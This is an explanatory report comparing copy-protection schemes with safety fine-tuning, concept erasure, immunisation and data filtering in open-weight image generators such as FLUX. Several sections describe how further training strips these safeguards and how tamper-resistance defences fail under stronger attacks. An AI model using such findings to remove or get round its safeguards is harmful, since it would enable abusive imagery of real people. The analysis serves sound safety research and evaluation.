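
The table gives the first public break of each scheme. The two streaming entries have no exact times because vendors introduced these systems on different devices in different years.

| Scheme and launch | Secret on the user's device | Launch to first public break | Could the vendor respond? | What the break opened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACS on HD DVD and Blu-ray, April 2006 | Device keys in each player or player program | 8 months for single films, 10 months for all discs | Yes, but only on new discs and after months | One film at a time, then every disc on sale | Licensing body still replaces keys |
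| HDCP version 1, February 2000 | Device keys in each player and screen | 10½ years | Only by moving to version 2 | The whole of version 1 | Version 2 in use, with known vulnerabilities |
| Widevine L3 (software) | Keys hidden in a program | Broken by January 2019 | Yes, by updating the software | Films sent at that level | Broken again in August 2026 |
| Widevine L1 and top-level PlayReady (hardware) | Keys inside a protected part of the processor | No published break of the design until 2026 | Yes, through servers and revocation, but no fix for the sound by June 2026 | Sound, but not video | Video design has no published break, but PlayReady certificates leaked in 2025 |
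| Denuvo, September 2014 | The whole game, with checks in its code | Under 3 months | Yes, in later games | Usually one game | Some new games fail within a month |
| Xbox One, November 2013 | Keys and start-up code in the chip | 12 years and 4 months | Not on consoles already sold | One console at a time, original model only | Broken, with little practical effect |

These times run until the public learned of each break, which may be later than the break itself. SlySoft kept a working key secret for as long as that was useful, and other companies or pirate groups have the same reason to stay silent. The table therefore gives the longest each scheme could have lasted.

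### What the longer-lived schemes had

The companies behind the more durable schemes kept control of part of the system after the sale. Microsoft controlled the Xbox One's chip, and a streaming service controls the server that issues licences. The AACS licensing body controlled only unsold discs. A developer who publishes an image generator's weights for use on any computer has less control than any of them.

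Storing secrets in hardware did the most to make them last. Attackers took AACS keys from PC programs, although standalone players held keys too, and Widevine's software level, L3, failed years before anyone published an attack on its hardware level. Both cases suggest that attackers target software when they can. They couldn't do this with the Xbox One, because Microsoft never released a version of the console's system for ordinary computers. However, a company cannot rewrite a chip after selling it, so the flaw in the original Xbox One is permanent, whereas Google has patched L3 more than once.

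Updates and online checks limit how long a break stays useful if the company can act faster than the attackers, but they don't stop the first break. Google can revoke a certificate in hours, while the AACS licensing body needed at least three months, longer than attackers usually took to find another key. Updates also reach only what the company still controls. They can stop a device from obtaining the next film, but a film already copied without its encryption no longer needs a licence.

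Publishers got value from Denuvo's weaker protection because they needed it to last only through the first weeks of sales. The same protection would be a failure on a Blu-ray film that a studio hopes to sell for twenty years. "Broken" is therefore a poor summary of Denuvo's record before 2026. But if attackers cut the time they need to break it from three months to two weeks, publishers lose nearly all of the benefit.

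A scheme may also last because few capable people want to break it. HDCP is the clearest example, and a lack of motive may have helped protect the Xbox One too. From 2016, Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists could do that without breaking its protection. Sony had allowed PlayStation 3 owners to install Linux, but it withdrew the option in 2010 after people had used Linux to attack the console. When the console was about four years old, a group called fail0verflow found a flaw in how Sony generated its keys and used it to bring Linux back. Motive can't explain the whole eight-year difference in how long the two consoles' protection lasted, because the PlayStation 3's was flawed in a way that the Xbox One's apparently was not. But by withdrawing Linux, Sony had given skilled people a reason to look for the flaw.

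## What does safety fine-tuning do in an open image generator?

The developer of an open-weight image generator has no chip or licence server to enforce restrictions after release, so a lasting safeguard must be in the weights before then. Safety fine-tuning builds in this safeguard by training the model to produce a different picture for certain requests.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, is the main documented case of safety fine-tuning in an open image generator. The company says its founders contributed to three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It has described its safeguards for several releases and published some test results, but nearly everything known about these safeguards comes from the company.

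### Filtering, training and testing FLUX.1 Kontext

FLUX.1 Kontext edits an uploaded photograph according to a typed instruction, such as to change the colour of a car. Black Forest Labs offers one version, [pro], only through its own servers. In 2025 it also published the weights of [dev], a 12-billion-parameter version that runs on consumer hardware. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, capable editing models had previously been available only as proprietary tools. Open editing models make NCII easier to produce, because the user can upload a photograph of the victim.

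Black Forest Labs says, in an account NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model, that it began by filtering several categories of "not safe for work" material out of the pre-training data, the huge collection from which a model first learns to draw. It then worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, to remove known CSAM from the data for later stages of training. The charity keeps a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of abuse images it has already identified, according to its *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). Checking data against the list can find copies of those images but can't detect new ones.

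The company then did "multiple rounds of targeted fine-tuning" to stop users from generating CSAM or NCII, whether from a written prompt or by altering an uploaded picture. Between rounds, it had outside testers try to obtain abusive images from 21 checkpoints of [pro] and [dev] (copies of the models saved partway through training), and it used the results to look for further improvements. A final outside test covered the versions the company proposed to release.

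Black Forest Labs reported that both final versions showed "very high resilience" and that [dev] resisted abuse better than similar open-weight models. It approved the release on that basis. But it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether one attempt at abuse in a hundred succeeded or one in ten thousand.

Safety fine-tuning matters much more for [dev] than for [pro]. [pro] runs on the company's servers, where customers cannot remove the filters for CSAM and NCII. The [dev] download includes filters, and its licence requires users to run them or check the images by hand, but the model works without the filters.

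### How training can suppress a concept

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between pictures the developer wants and pictures it would rather the model never drew. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, the model's technical report, give the loss used to train it. A loss is a measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖v(xₜ, t, y, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

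This is the squared error from the first section, with the uploaded picture y and the written instruction c added. Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise and xₜ is their mixture. If the correct value at one point is −1 and the network predicts −0.7, that point adds 0.09 to the loss. FLUX does the same arithmetic on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. The loss falls whenever the network predicts the training pictures more accurately, whatever they show.

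To suppress a concept, the developer needs a different correct answer for some requests and some protection for everything else. A general safety objective therefore has two terms:

safety loss = ‖v(xₜ, t, c\*) − v_target‖² + λ · ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

The first term steers the model's output away from the unwanted concept. In it, c\* is a prompt for that concept and v_target is a prediction that leads to some other picture. The second term is the ordinary loss on harmless prompts and pictures, which preserves the model's ability to draw them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, general quality may suffer, and if it is too large, the unwanted concept may remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the aim as removing undesired concepts while preserving the model's general abilities.

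Researchers published several methods of this kind in 2023, under names such as concept erasure and concept ablation, to address copyright as well as sexual images. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet. The researchers took a noisy picture of an ordinary cat and trained the model to make the same prediction for the prompt "Grumpy Cat" as it already made for "cat". They kept the ordinary training loss on pictures of cats as the preserving term. After about five minutes of training, the model produced some other cat when prompted for Grumpy Cat.

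Kumari and colleagues also tried the cruder approach of increasing the model's error on pictures of Grumpy Cat without specifying what it should draw instead. This damaged closely related concepts, such as similar breeds of cat, more than giving the model a definite alternative did.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed no substitute concept. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and ran it twice on the same noisy picture, once with a prompt for the unwanted concept and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the concept contributes. They then trained the new model to go the opposite way:

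target = p₀ − η · (p_c − p₀)

Here p₀ is the frozen model's prediction without a prompt, p_c is its prediction with the prompt, and η sets the strength. If p₀ is 0.5 and p_c is 0.7 at one point, the concept adds 0.2, and with η = 1 the target is 0.3. When a user later asks for the concept, the new model's prediction is 0.2 below p₀ instead of 0.2 above it.

Gandikota and colleagues limited this method's side effects by choosing which weights to train, rather than by adding a separate term to preserve other concepts. To remove an artist's style, they changed only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, so that other styles stayed largely intact. To remove nudity, they changed the other layers, because a model can draw a naked person even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity.

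To restrict edits, the developer can apply the same idea to an uploaded photograph paired with an instruction. The target might be the unchanged photograph.

Black Forest Labs appears not to have published its safety objective. Batifol and colleagues give the ordinary loss in full but cover the safety training in one sentence, which mentions "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training". A classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Adversarial training for safety usually means training a model on attempts to defeat its safeguards, though the same report also uses the term for a technique that speeds up generation. Black Forest Labs' later model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, describes "inhibiting certain behaviors and suppressing certain concepts". This would fit a two-term objective, but also other methods.

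In both of the 2023 methods, the loss depends only on what the model predicts. Training can therefore lower the loss by redirecting a request while leaving in the weights much of what the model needs to draw the unwanted picture. Gandikota and colleagues were right that erasure, unlike an external filter, can't be switched off by deleting a program. They also wrote that nobody could circumvent their method "even if a user has access to model weights", and that this made the weights safe to distribute. But *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) cites numerous studies showing weaknesses in concept erasure as a safeguard for open-weight models.

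### The FLUX.2 evaluation

Black Forest Labs gave figures for the first time with its next family of models, FLUX.2, in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (24 February 2026). The family consists of a [dev] model with 32 billion parameters and four [klein] models with 4 to 9 billion each, all open-weight.

The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to run the tests. Cinder attacked the models before, during and after their safety training, and ran the same evaluation on rival models. It used about 3,800 prompts. Some were open requests for abusive images, while others were disguised requests or attempts to assemble an abusive picture from innocent parts. The editing tests added one or more uploaded pictures and included attempts to undress the person shown.

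Human labelers judged whether each picture was potential NCII, using criteria that included whether it showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. When the model didn't comply, they also recorded what it did instead, such as ignoring the instruction, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. This list is the closest thing to a public description of what FLUX.2's safety training makes the model do with a forbidden request. The company used the labels to refine that training.

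The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Safety fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints. The small [klein] models, which the company expected people to run at home most often, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

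The tenfold difference is probably too large to come entirely from the way Black Forest Labs set up the test, but there are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. The company chose the tester, Cinder, and published only a summary. It also used Cinder's findings to improve FLUX.2 during development, which rival developers presumably couldn't do, so FLUX.2 may have been better prepared for Cinder's kinds of attack than for other testers'.

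The company also reported failure rates only relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the published comparison doesn't show how often any model failed. If Hunyuan had produced an abusive picture for half of the 3,800 prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would have produced 190. If Hunyuan had failed on only 5 percent of prompts, the better model would have produced 19.

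Few outsiders can check whether safety fine-tuning stops a model from producing CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* notes that generating CSAM to test a model is illegal.

The evaluation was also narrow by design. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, points out that a release can meet a safety standard aimed at preventing CSAM and NCII and still be unsafe by a broader one. Its tests of 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Depictions of hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, which fits with developers concentrating on sexual content. The paper adds that part of the rise may reflect better image quality, since a more realistic picture of violence is more likely to count as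 unsafe.

### What the evaluation could not measure

All of Cinder's results describe the models as Black Forest Labs trained them. The company says the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and gives fine-tuning and LoRA adapters as examples. This is a serious limitation for an open-weight model, because the people most determined to make abusive images are also the most likely to try changing the weights.

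A model that resists all 3,800 prompts might lose its safeguards after ten minutes of further training, or it might keep them through months of it. The prompt tests don't measure how well the safeguards withstand retraining. Similarly, someone testing a licensed DVD player in 1998 could have pressed every button, found no way to copy a film and concluded that the protection was excellent, without learning how easily a programmer could extract the key from Xing's software.

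Black Forest Labs nevertheless expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models, and writes that they should raise the "expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone trying to restore the unsafe behaviour. It also counts on hosting sites to remove abusive adapters. The expectation is reasonable to a point, since a rival model with no safety training has none to remove. But the company doesn't say how much time, money or training data it would take to overcome the barrier.

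The company reports that earlier checkpoints had roughly 4 to 50 times as many vulnerabilities as the finished models, even though it had already filtered the pre-training data. Those checkpoints could evidently still produce many of the pictures that the later fine-tuning suppressed. If the fine-tuning mainly redirected requests, someone who re-trains the finished model may only have to restore that ability.

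*Evaluation without Generation* describes testing a model under further training as a standard way to judge whether its safety training withstands attack. Cinder did not run such a test, perhaps for legal reasons, since a full one would mean training a model to make illegal images. But researchers can use harmless substitutes. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), for example, compares erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. Results for objects and styles might not carry over exactly to abusive images, but they would give at least a rough idea of how hard the safety training is to remove.

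The missing test matters more because the company encourages people to re-train its models. On the model card for the smallest undistilled FLUX.2 model, it describes the model as "ideal for fine-tuning" and LoRA training, and says it fits in about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hugging Face has reported more than 229,000 downloads of it in a month. Most of these users presumably want to teach it a drawing style or a product range. Their training adjusts the same weights that hold the safeguard, so a developer can't easily allow it while preventing fine-tuning that removes the safeguard.

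The same is true of the company's newer open-weight model, released on 15 October 2026. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the model has 5.6 billion parameters, can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and comes in a base version built for fine-tuning, with support for LoRA training from release. The announcement ranks it against rivals such as Qwen-Image 2.1 for picture quality and speed. Black Forest Labs' public summary of the FLUX 3 training data (2026) describes the image datasets as safety-filtered. It is unclear whether Black Forest Labs, or any other developer of an open-weight image generator released since February 2026, has tested its safeguards under further training.

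Black Forest Labs is more selective about who can re-train its newest model. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) offers that model through the company's servers and invites businesses to license FLUX weights and fine-tune them on their own data. The company at least knows who those customers are, but it does not know everyone who has downloaded [klein].

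## What happens to the safeguard when the model is trained further?

Training an open-weight image generator to draw in a cartoon style can weaken its safeguards, even if the user doesn't intend it. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, demonstrated this in *Safety Alignment Backfires* in December 2024. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can weaken them further, and several research groups have since tried to build safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

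### Losing a safeguard by accident

The KAIST team made two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity suppressed, one using the erasure method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023 and the other using a published method from some of the KAIST researchers. The team then fine-tuned each version on three collections of cartoon-style drawings, after checking by hand that none of the drawings showed nudity. Before and after this fine-tuning, the researchers gave the models prompts that tend to produce nudity and counted the pictures with exposed body parts. The table averages the results over the three collections.

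| How the team suppressed nudity | Before the harmless training | After it | After it, with the safeguard detached during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 56.5% | 50.8% | – |
| Erasure, by full fine-tuning | 11.5% | 27.4% | – |
| Erasure, as an adapter | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| KAIST method, by full fine-tuning | 4.3% | 24.8% | – |
| KAIST method, as an adapter | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

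All four safeguards weakened, though none failed completely. If a return to the unprotected model's 50.8 percent counts as a total loss, training on the harmless drawings undid between 27 and 54 percent of the protection. The drawings closest to what the safeguard suppressed did the most damage. In one exception, the team applied erasure by full fine-tuning and then trained an adapter on top, and a broader measure of unsafe pictures barely changed, from 9.2 to 8.9 percent.

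The researchers saw something similar in FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier Black Forest Labs text-to-image model. Before fine-tuning, it almost never added an artist's signature, even when the prompt asked for one. After the researchers trained it on harmless cartoons, the share of pictures with signatures rose from 3 to 25 percent. The cartoons had no signatures, so the model must have kept the ability to draw them. After the fine-tuning, it also produced more nude figures, but this result is harder to interpret than the ones for Stable Diffusion because Black Forest Labs had not published how much safety training the model had received.

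The team's remedy is to keep the safeguard in a separate adapter. The user removes this adapter, trains a cartoon adapter on the bare model, and then puts the safeguard back. The finished model uses W + S + C, where W is the original table of weights, S the safety adapter and C the cartoon adapter. The last column of the table shows that this preserved nearly all the protection against nudity, and the quality of the drawings hardly suffered. It worked less well for other harmful material, where the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 41 to 49 percent, compared with 67 percent after ordinary training.

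This approach is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, and to a hobbyist who wants to keep the safeguard. It can't restrain anyone else, because anyone who removes the safeguard for training can leave it off. In that respect it is no better than an external filter, and the team calls it an "intermediate solution".

### Why the weights drift back

Safety fine-tuning changes the weights, and nothing keeps those changes in place after release. The developer's safety loss contains a term that steers the model away from the unwanted concept, but a hobbyist's training has no such term. It only reduces the error on the new pictures and will change any weight that helps do so.

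Re-training on harmless pictures can undo safety training by accident. Suppose a model had a single weight, which the original training set to 1.0. Safety fine-tuning lowers it to 0.4, and the unwanted pictures stop. A hobbyist then trains the model on cartoons, which happen to fit best when the weight is 0.9. Each training step raises the weight, and somewhere along the way the unwanted pictures return, although nobody intended it. A real model has billions of weights that interact, but a similar thing can happen. The original training made the model good at drawing in general, so learning to draw cartoons better may move the weights back towards their original values.

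The timing in the KAIST experiments fits this explanation. Nudity returned early in training, before the model had learned the cartoon style. The researchers also examined the cartoon adapter by itself and found that it had partly learned the reverse of the safeguard. That would explain why taking the safeguard off during training helped, because the new adapter then had nothing to cancel.

An Xbox One checks for Microsoft's signature before it runs a program, but nothing in an image generator checks whether its weights are still the ones its developer released. If a developer added such a check to the software, the user could remove it.

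### Training a model to resist training

A developer who can't prevent later training might still be able to stop it from teaching the model an unwanted concept. In what researchers call immunisation, the developer changes the weights before release so that the model learns the concept badly, or not at all, but can still learn everything else.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, set out to do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method alternates between two kinds of training step. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, to preserve the model's general ability. The other reduces an immunisation loss on examples of the unwanted concept:

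immunisation loss = −(error on unwanted pictures) + β · (distance of internal signals from random noise)

Because of the minus sign, reducing this loss increases the model's error on unwanted pictures. But the network's final layers can produce rubbish while the earlier ones still hold the information needed to draw the concept, which later training could recover. The second term therefore pushes the signals inside the network towards random noise, and β sets the weight of this term. Abdalla and colleagues also calculate that alternating the two kinds of step, rather than adding the losses together, produces a correction that stops the immunisation from undoing the work on safe pictures.

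They tested GIFT on 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit content, and compared it with the 2023 erasure method and with IMMA, an earlier immunisation method. Erasure gave almost no protection against re-training, contrary to what Gandikota and colleagues had expected. A model that had "forgotten" Van Gogh could paint in his style again within 100 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). IMMA did prevent relearning, but it also damaged the model's ability to draw and learn unrelated things, which would make developers reluctant to adopt it if their users want to fine-tune.

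GIFT came out between the two. It blocked Van Gogh's style completely for about 600 training steps. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. For explicit content, the model continued to produce noise or failed pictures, while learning harmless concepts normally.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of open-weight video generators, credits GIFT with resisting "up to 2,500 steps" of fine-tuning on explicit content. The figure is correct, but 2,500 steps is where the test ended. GIFT's designers looked at sample pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, so the model might have given way at 2,600 or held out much longer. The figure also doesn't apply to artists' styles, where the complete block ended at around 600 steps. Even 2,500 steps may take only minutes.

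Abdalla and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees anything, and they list further limits. It handles one concept at a time, whereas a developer has to suppress many. It needs a representative set of unwanted examples, and it may harm safe pictures that resemble unwanted ones.

Outside tests of such methods have been discouraging. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four immunisation defences, three of them on image generators. Their protection weakened substantially, and sometimes disappeared, when the later training differed from what their designers had planned for. GIFT was not among the four, so its good results still come from its own designers.

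### A photograph that the model should refuse to edit

A newer defence concerns edits to uploaded pictures, the type of misuse that Black Forest Labs' edit restrictions are meant to stop. People can already add a nearly invisible pattern to a photograph before publishing it, which confuses some editing models. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained the model itself to respond to the pattern, so that its attempts to edit a protected picture go wrong. Like DRM's "do not copy" mark, the pattern protects nothing unless the system reading it responds, so this defence depends on whether the model's response survives re-training.

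Kang and colleagues measured how much edits of a protected picture differed from edits of the same picture without the pattern. An ordinary model scored 0.225, and the specially trained one scored 0.751. A single pass of hostile re-training removed the difference. The researchers then simulated hostile training in advance and adjusted the model's weights to try to make its protection survive. After a short simulation, the model still lost its protection within one pass. After a longer simulation, it started at 0.743 and still scored 0.622 after twenty passes, when the test ended.

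The extra preparation made the model less faithful for every user. Its reconstructions of unprotected pictures were 5.2 decibels worse than those of the model without the preparation, or about 3.3 times the squared error. The result also varied, as a second run ended at 0.495 instead of 0.622. Kang and colleagues assume that nobody can get the original version of the parts they changed, which is false for a model whose unprotected version is already public. They call their own improvement "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security", a GPU being the graphics card in a home computer.

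### Evidence from language models

Researchers have tested lasting safeguards much more thoroughly on language models than on image generators. Safety training usually teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers test whether it still refuses after further training on examples of compliance. The results in this part therefore concern a different kind of model and a somewhat different safeguard.

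*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen recent defences into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but ties that learning to a collapse in general ability, so whoever removes the safeguard ends up with a useless model. GIFT would count as anchoring.

All fifteen defences, they argue, account for only a limited range of what someone re-training the model might do. Some protect against changes to the weights up to a certain size, and others against a short simulated attack. Self-destructing models are usually set up before release to lose ability when they learn something harmful. Whoever re-trains the model decides how long to train after the defence is fixed, so they can go past the point its designers prepared for. The developer can't respond because the weights are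 already public.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four open-weight language models, then re-trained every defended model at three different learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for a harmful request, and checked general ability with multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also trained undefended copies the same way.

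All 72 defended models were more harmful after further training than at release. The average rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Meta's Llama-3.1, the six defences made almost no difference at the highest learning rate. The defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness from exceeding 0.069. Even before any attack, though, the defended Zephyr answered only 42.5 percent of the ability questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended one. VAA failed on Qwen3, but in a way that might still frustrate an attacker. Harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the share of correct answers dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, close to what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. But attacks often caused no such loss of ability. In one run on Llama-2, harmfulness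 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved.

Each of these tests was run only once, with one set of harmful examples, and nine of the fifteen defences went untested. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they can't say whether VAA would have protected Zephyr beyond their longest run.

In a broader study, *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which already had an added defence, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the most damaging version, but accepted it only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results can mislead. One model looked very harmful after unrestricted tampering, but its score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent, so it would have been of little use to anyone.

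Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. TAR, the most resistant of the five added defences, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test, before any tampering, from about 45 percent to about 18 percent. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

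Harmless fine-tuning also made the language models more harmful, as it had done with the KAIST team's image generators. Saad Hossain, who led the work, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe regardless of who modifies it.

### Claimed and measured resistance

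Designers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers test them, the best last for several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. A developer who relies on the designers' figures could therefore overestimate how much retraining a safeguard will withstand.

A designer can report misleadingly good results without being dishonest, because they have to choose some form of re-training to defend against and it is natural to test the defence against the same form. Hossain and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, and on one model it cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence they tuned in this way kept harmfulness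 below 0.82 on any model.

Some claims are even less reliable. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier study of two well-known defences, TAR and RepNoise, in which ordinary changes to the test, such as a different random starting point, overturned conclusions from the original papers. Researchers also lack a standard way to measure success. One group counts refusals and another measures how useful the answers are, and a defence can look strong because its designers stopped training early or ignored the damage to the model.

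A fair measurement of tamper resistance would follow the model throughout re-training and continue well past the point where the designers stopped. It would record general ability as well as harmfulness, because an attack that destroys the model's general ability has not succeeded. It also needs an undefended copy put through the same training, to show whether the safeguard delayed the harm or the training was simply slow. Even then, the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could do, since someone may later find a better method.

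Tse and colleagues accept much of this, which is notable because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, helped write their framework. They warn that tests can make a safeguard look more durable to reviewers than it is, and they want developers to attach wider uncertainty to risk estimates for open-weight models than for models kept on a company's own servers.

### Do the language results apply to image generators?

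The findings on language models probably apply in large part to image generators, because both kinds of model have the same underlying weakness and the methods overlap. GIFT's second term, which pushes internal signals towards noise, is adapted from RepNoise, a defence for language models. Zloczower and colleagues did not test that family of defences, so their 72 runs don't bear directly on GIFT, but RepNoise was one of the two defences whose claims had already proved fragile.

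The results from language models may not apply to image generators. A language model trained to refuse can usually still produce the answer, so tampering only has to remove the refusal. Some image defences try to damage the model's ability to draw the unwanted content, which could take more work to restore. Image quality is also harder to judge than answers to multiple-choice questions, and users may accept a generator that draws slightly worse hands once its safeguard is removed. The language results don't show how much image quality an attacker would lose.

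The larger gap is between the models tested in research and the ones people now use. The KAIST team's main experiments, GIFT and the photograph defence all used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, which are far smaller than FLUX.2 [dev]. Commercial developers have published little to fill this gap. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators, and none mentioned a defence against tampering or a test of the model under further training.

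## Does leaving material out of the training data hold better?

In language models, data filtering has held up much better under further training than safety fine-tuning has, at least for specialist scientific knowledge. Filtering has worked less well in image generators. Those trained on filtered pictures still drew much of what the researchers had tried to exclude, partly because a model can combine things it learned separately.

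### Suppressed and never learned

Safety fine-tuning starts with a model that can probably already draw the unwanted picture. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that barely change, which would explain why a little more training brings them back. The KAIST experiments fit this description, since nudity came back before the models had learned the cartoon style.

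*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* makes a similar distinction for image generators. After the concept of a dog is erased, a model may still have the knowledge it needs to draw one but avoid doing so, or the erasure may have destroyed that knowledge. Someone who asks for a dog can't tell which has happened, because both models may return a good picture of something else.

Data filtering is meant to stop the ability from forming. If no training picture shows a dog, training never adjusts the weights towards drawing one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for acting this early because an ability that a model has after its main training is "extremely hard" to remove.

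But a model can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from scraps of French in otherwise English documents. A filter that catches most of the unwanted material may therefore leave enough for a model to learn from, and a model can produce some unwanted pictures without having seen direct examples.

### How permitted concepts combine

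In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations, but the models learned to draw others too. A model that has seen red circles, red triangles and blue circles can produce a blue triangle.

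Full-size generators can do this too, though not reliably. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards and goldfish in novel colours, but when prompted for a coloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting instead.

Okawa and colleagues found that a model's success with a combination depends on its success with each part, multiplied together. If a model gets each of two parts right 90 percent of the time, it gets both right in about 81 percent of pictures. If filtering cuts one part to 30 percent, the combination falls to 27 percent. Filtering out one part therefore lowers success with every combination that needs it, but doesn't eliminate those combinations unless the model can no longer produce that part at all.

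Recombination has limits. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew unseen sizes correctly 97 percent of the time within that range, but only 52 percent outside it. When the task combined skills such as colour and shape, the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. Large web collections contain an enormous variety of combinations, so commercial models are probably better at recombination than the small models in these experiments.

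A central problem in filtering for CSAM is that a model can combine concepts it learned separately. US law defines CSAM by two elements together, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing abuse images is therefore not enough. Child-safety groups advise developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Black Forest Labs instead filtered out sexual material.

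### The same model on cleaner and dirtier data

Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce sexually explicit pictures although its developers had filtered its training data. But released models differ in too many ways to show how much filtering helps. In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow model from scratch several times, changing only the training pictures.

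An automatic classifier rated between 0 and 9.6 percent of the training pictures unsafe. It covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and weapons. The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them chosen to elicit unsafe pictures, and ran the classifier on the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe results | Unsafe results after fine-tuning on safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
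| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 1.2% unsafe | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| None unsafe, according to one classifier | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| None unsafe, according to any of four classifiers | 13.6% | – |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but the effect diminished. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than one percentage point to the rate of unsafe pictures. The proportion mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6 percent in a collection of 7.9 million and 26.2 percent in a collection of one million. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model's rate was around 1 percent, so cleaner data made a difference only when someone was trying to get unsafe pictures.

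The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data affected nudity and sexual content most strongly and showed no clear relationship with hate and self-harm. Filtering may therefore be more effective against the images Black Forest Labs worries about than against unsafe images overall.

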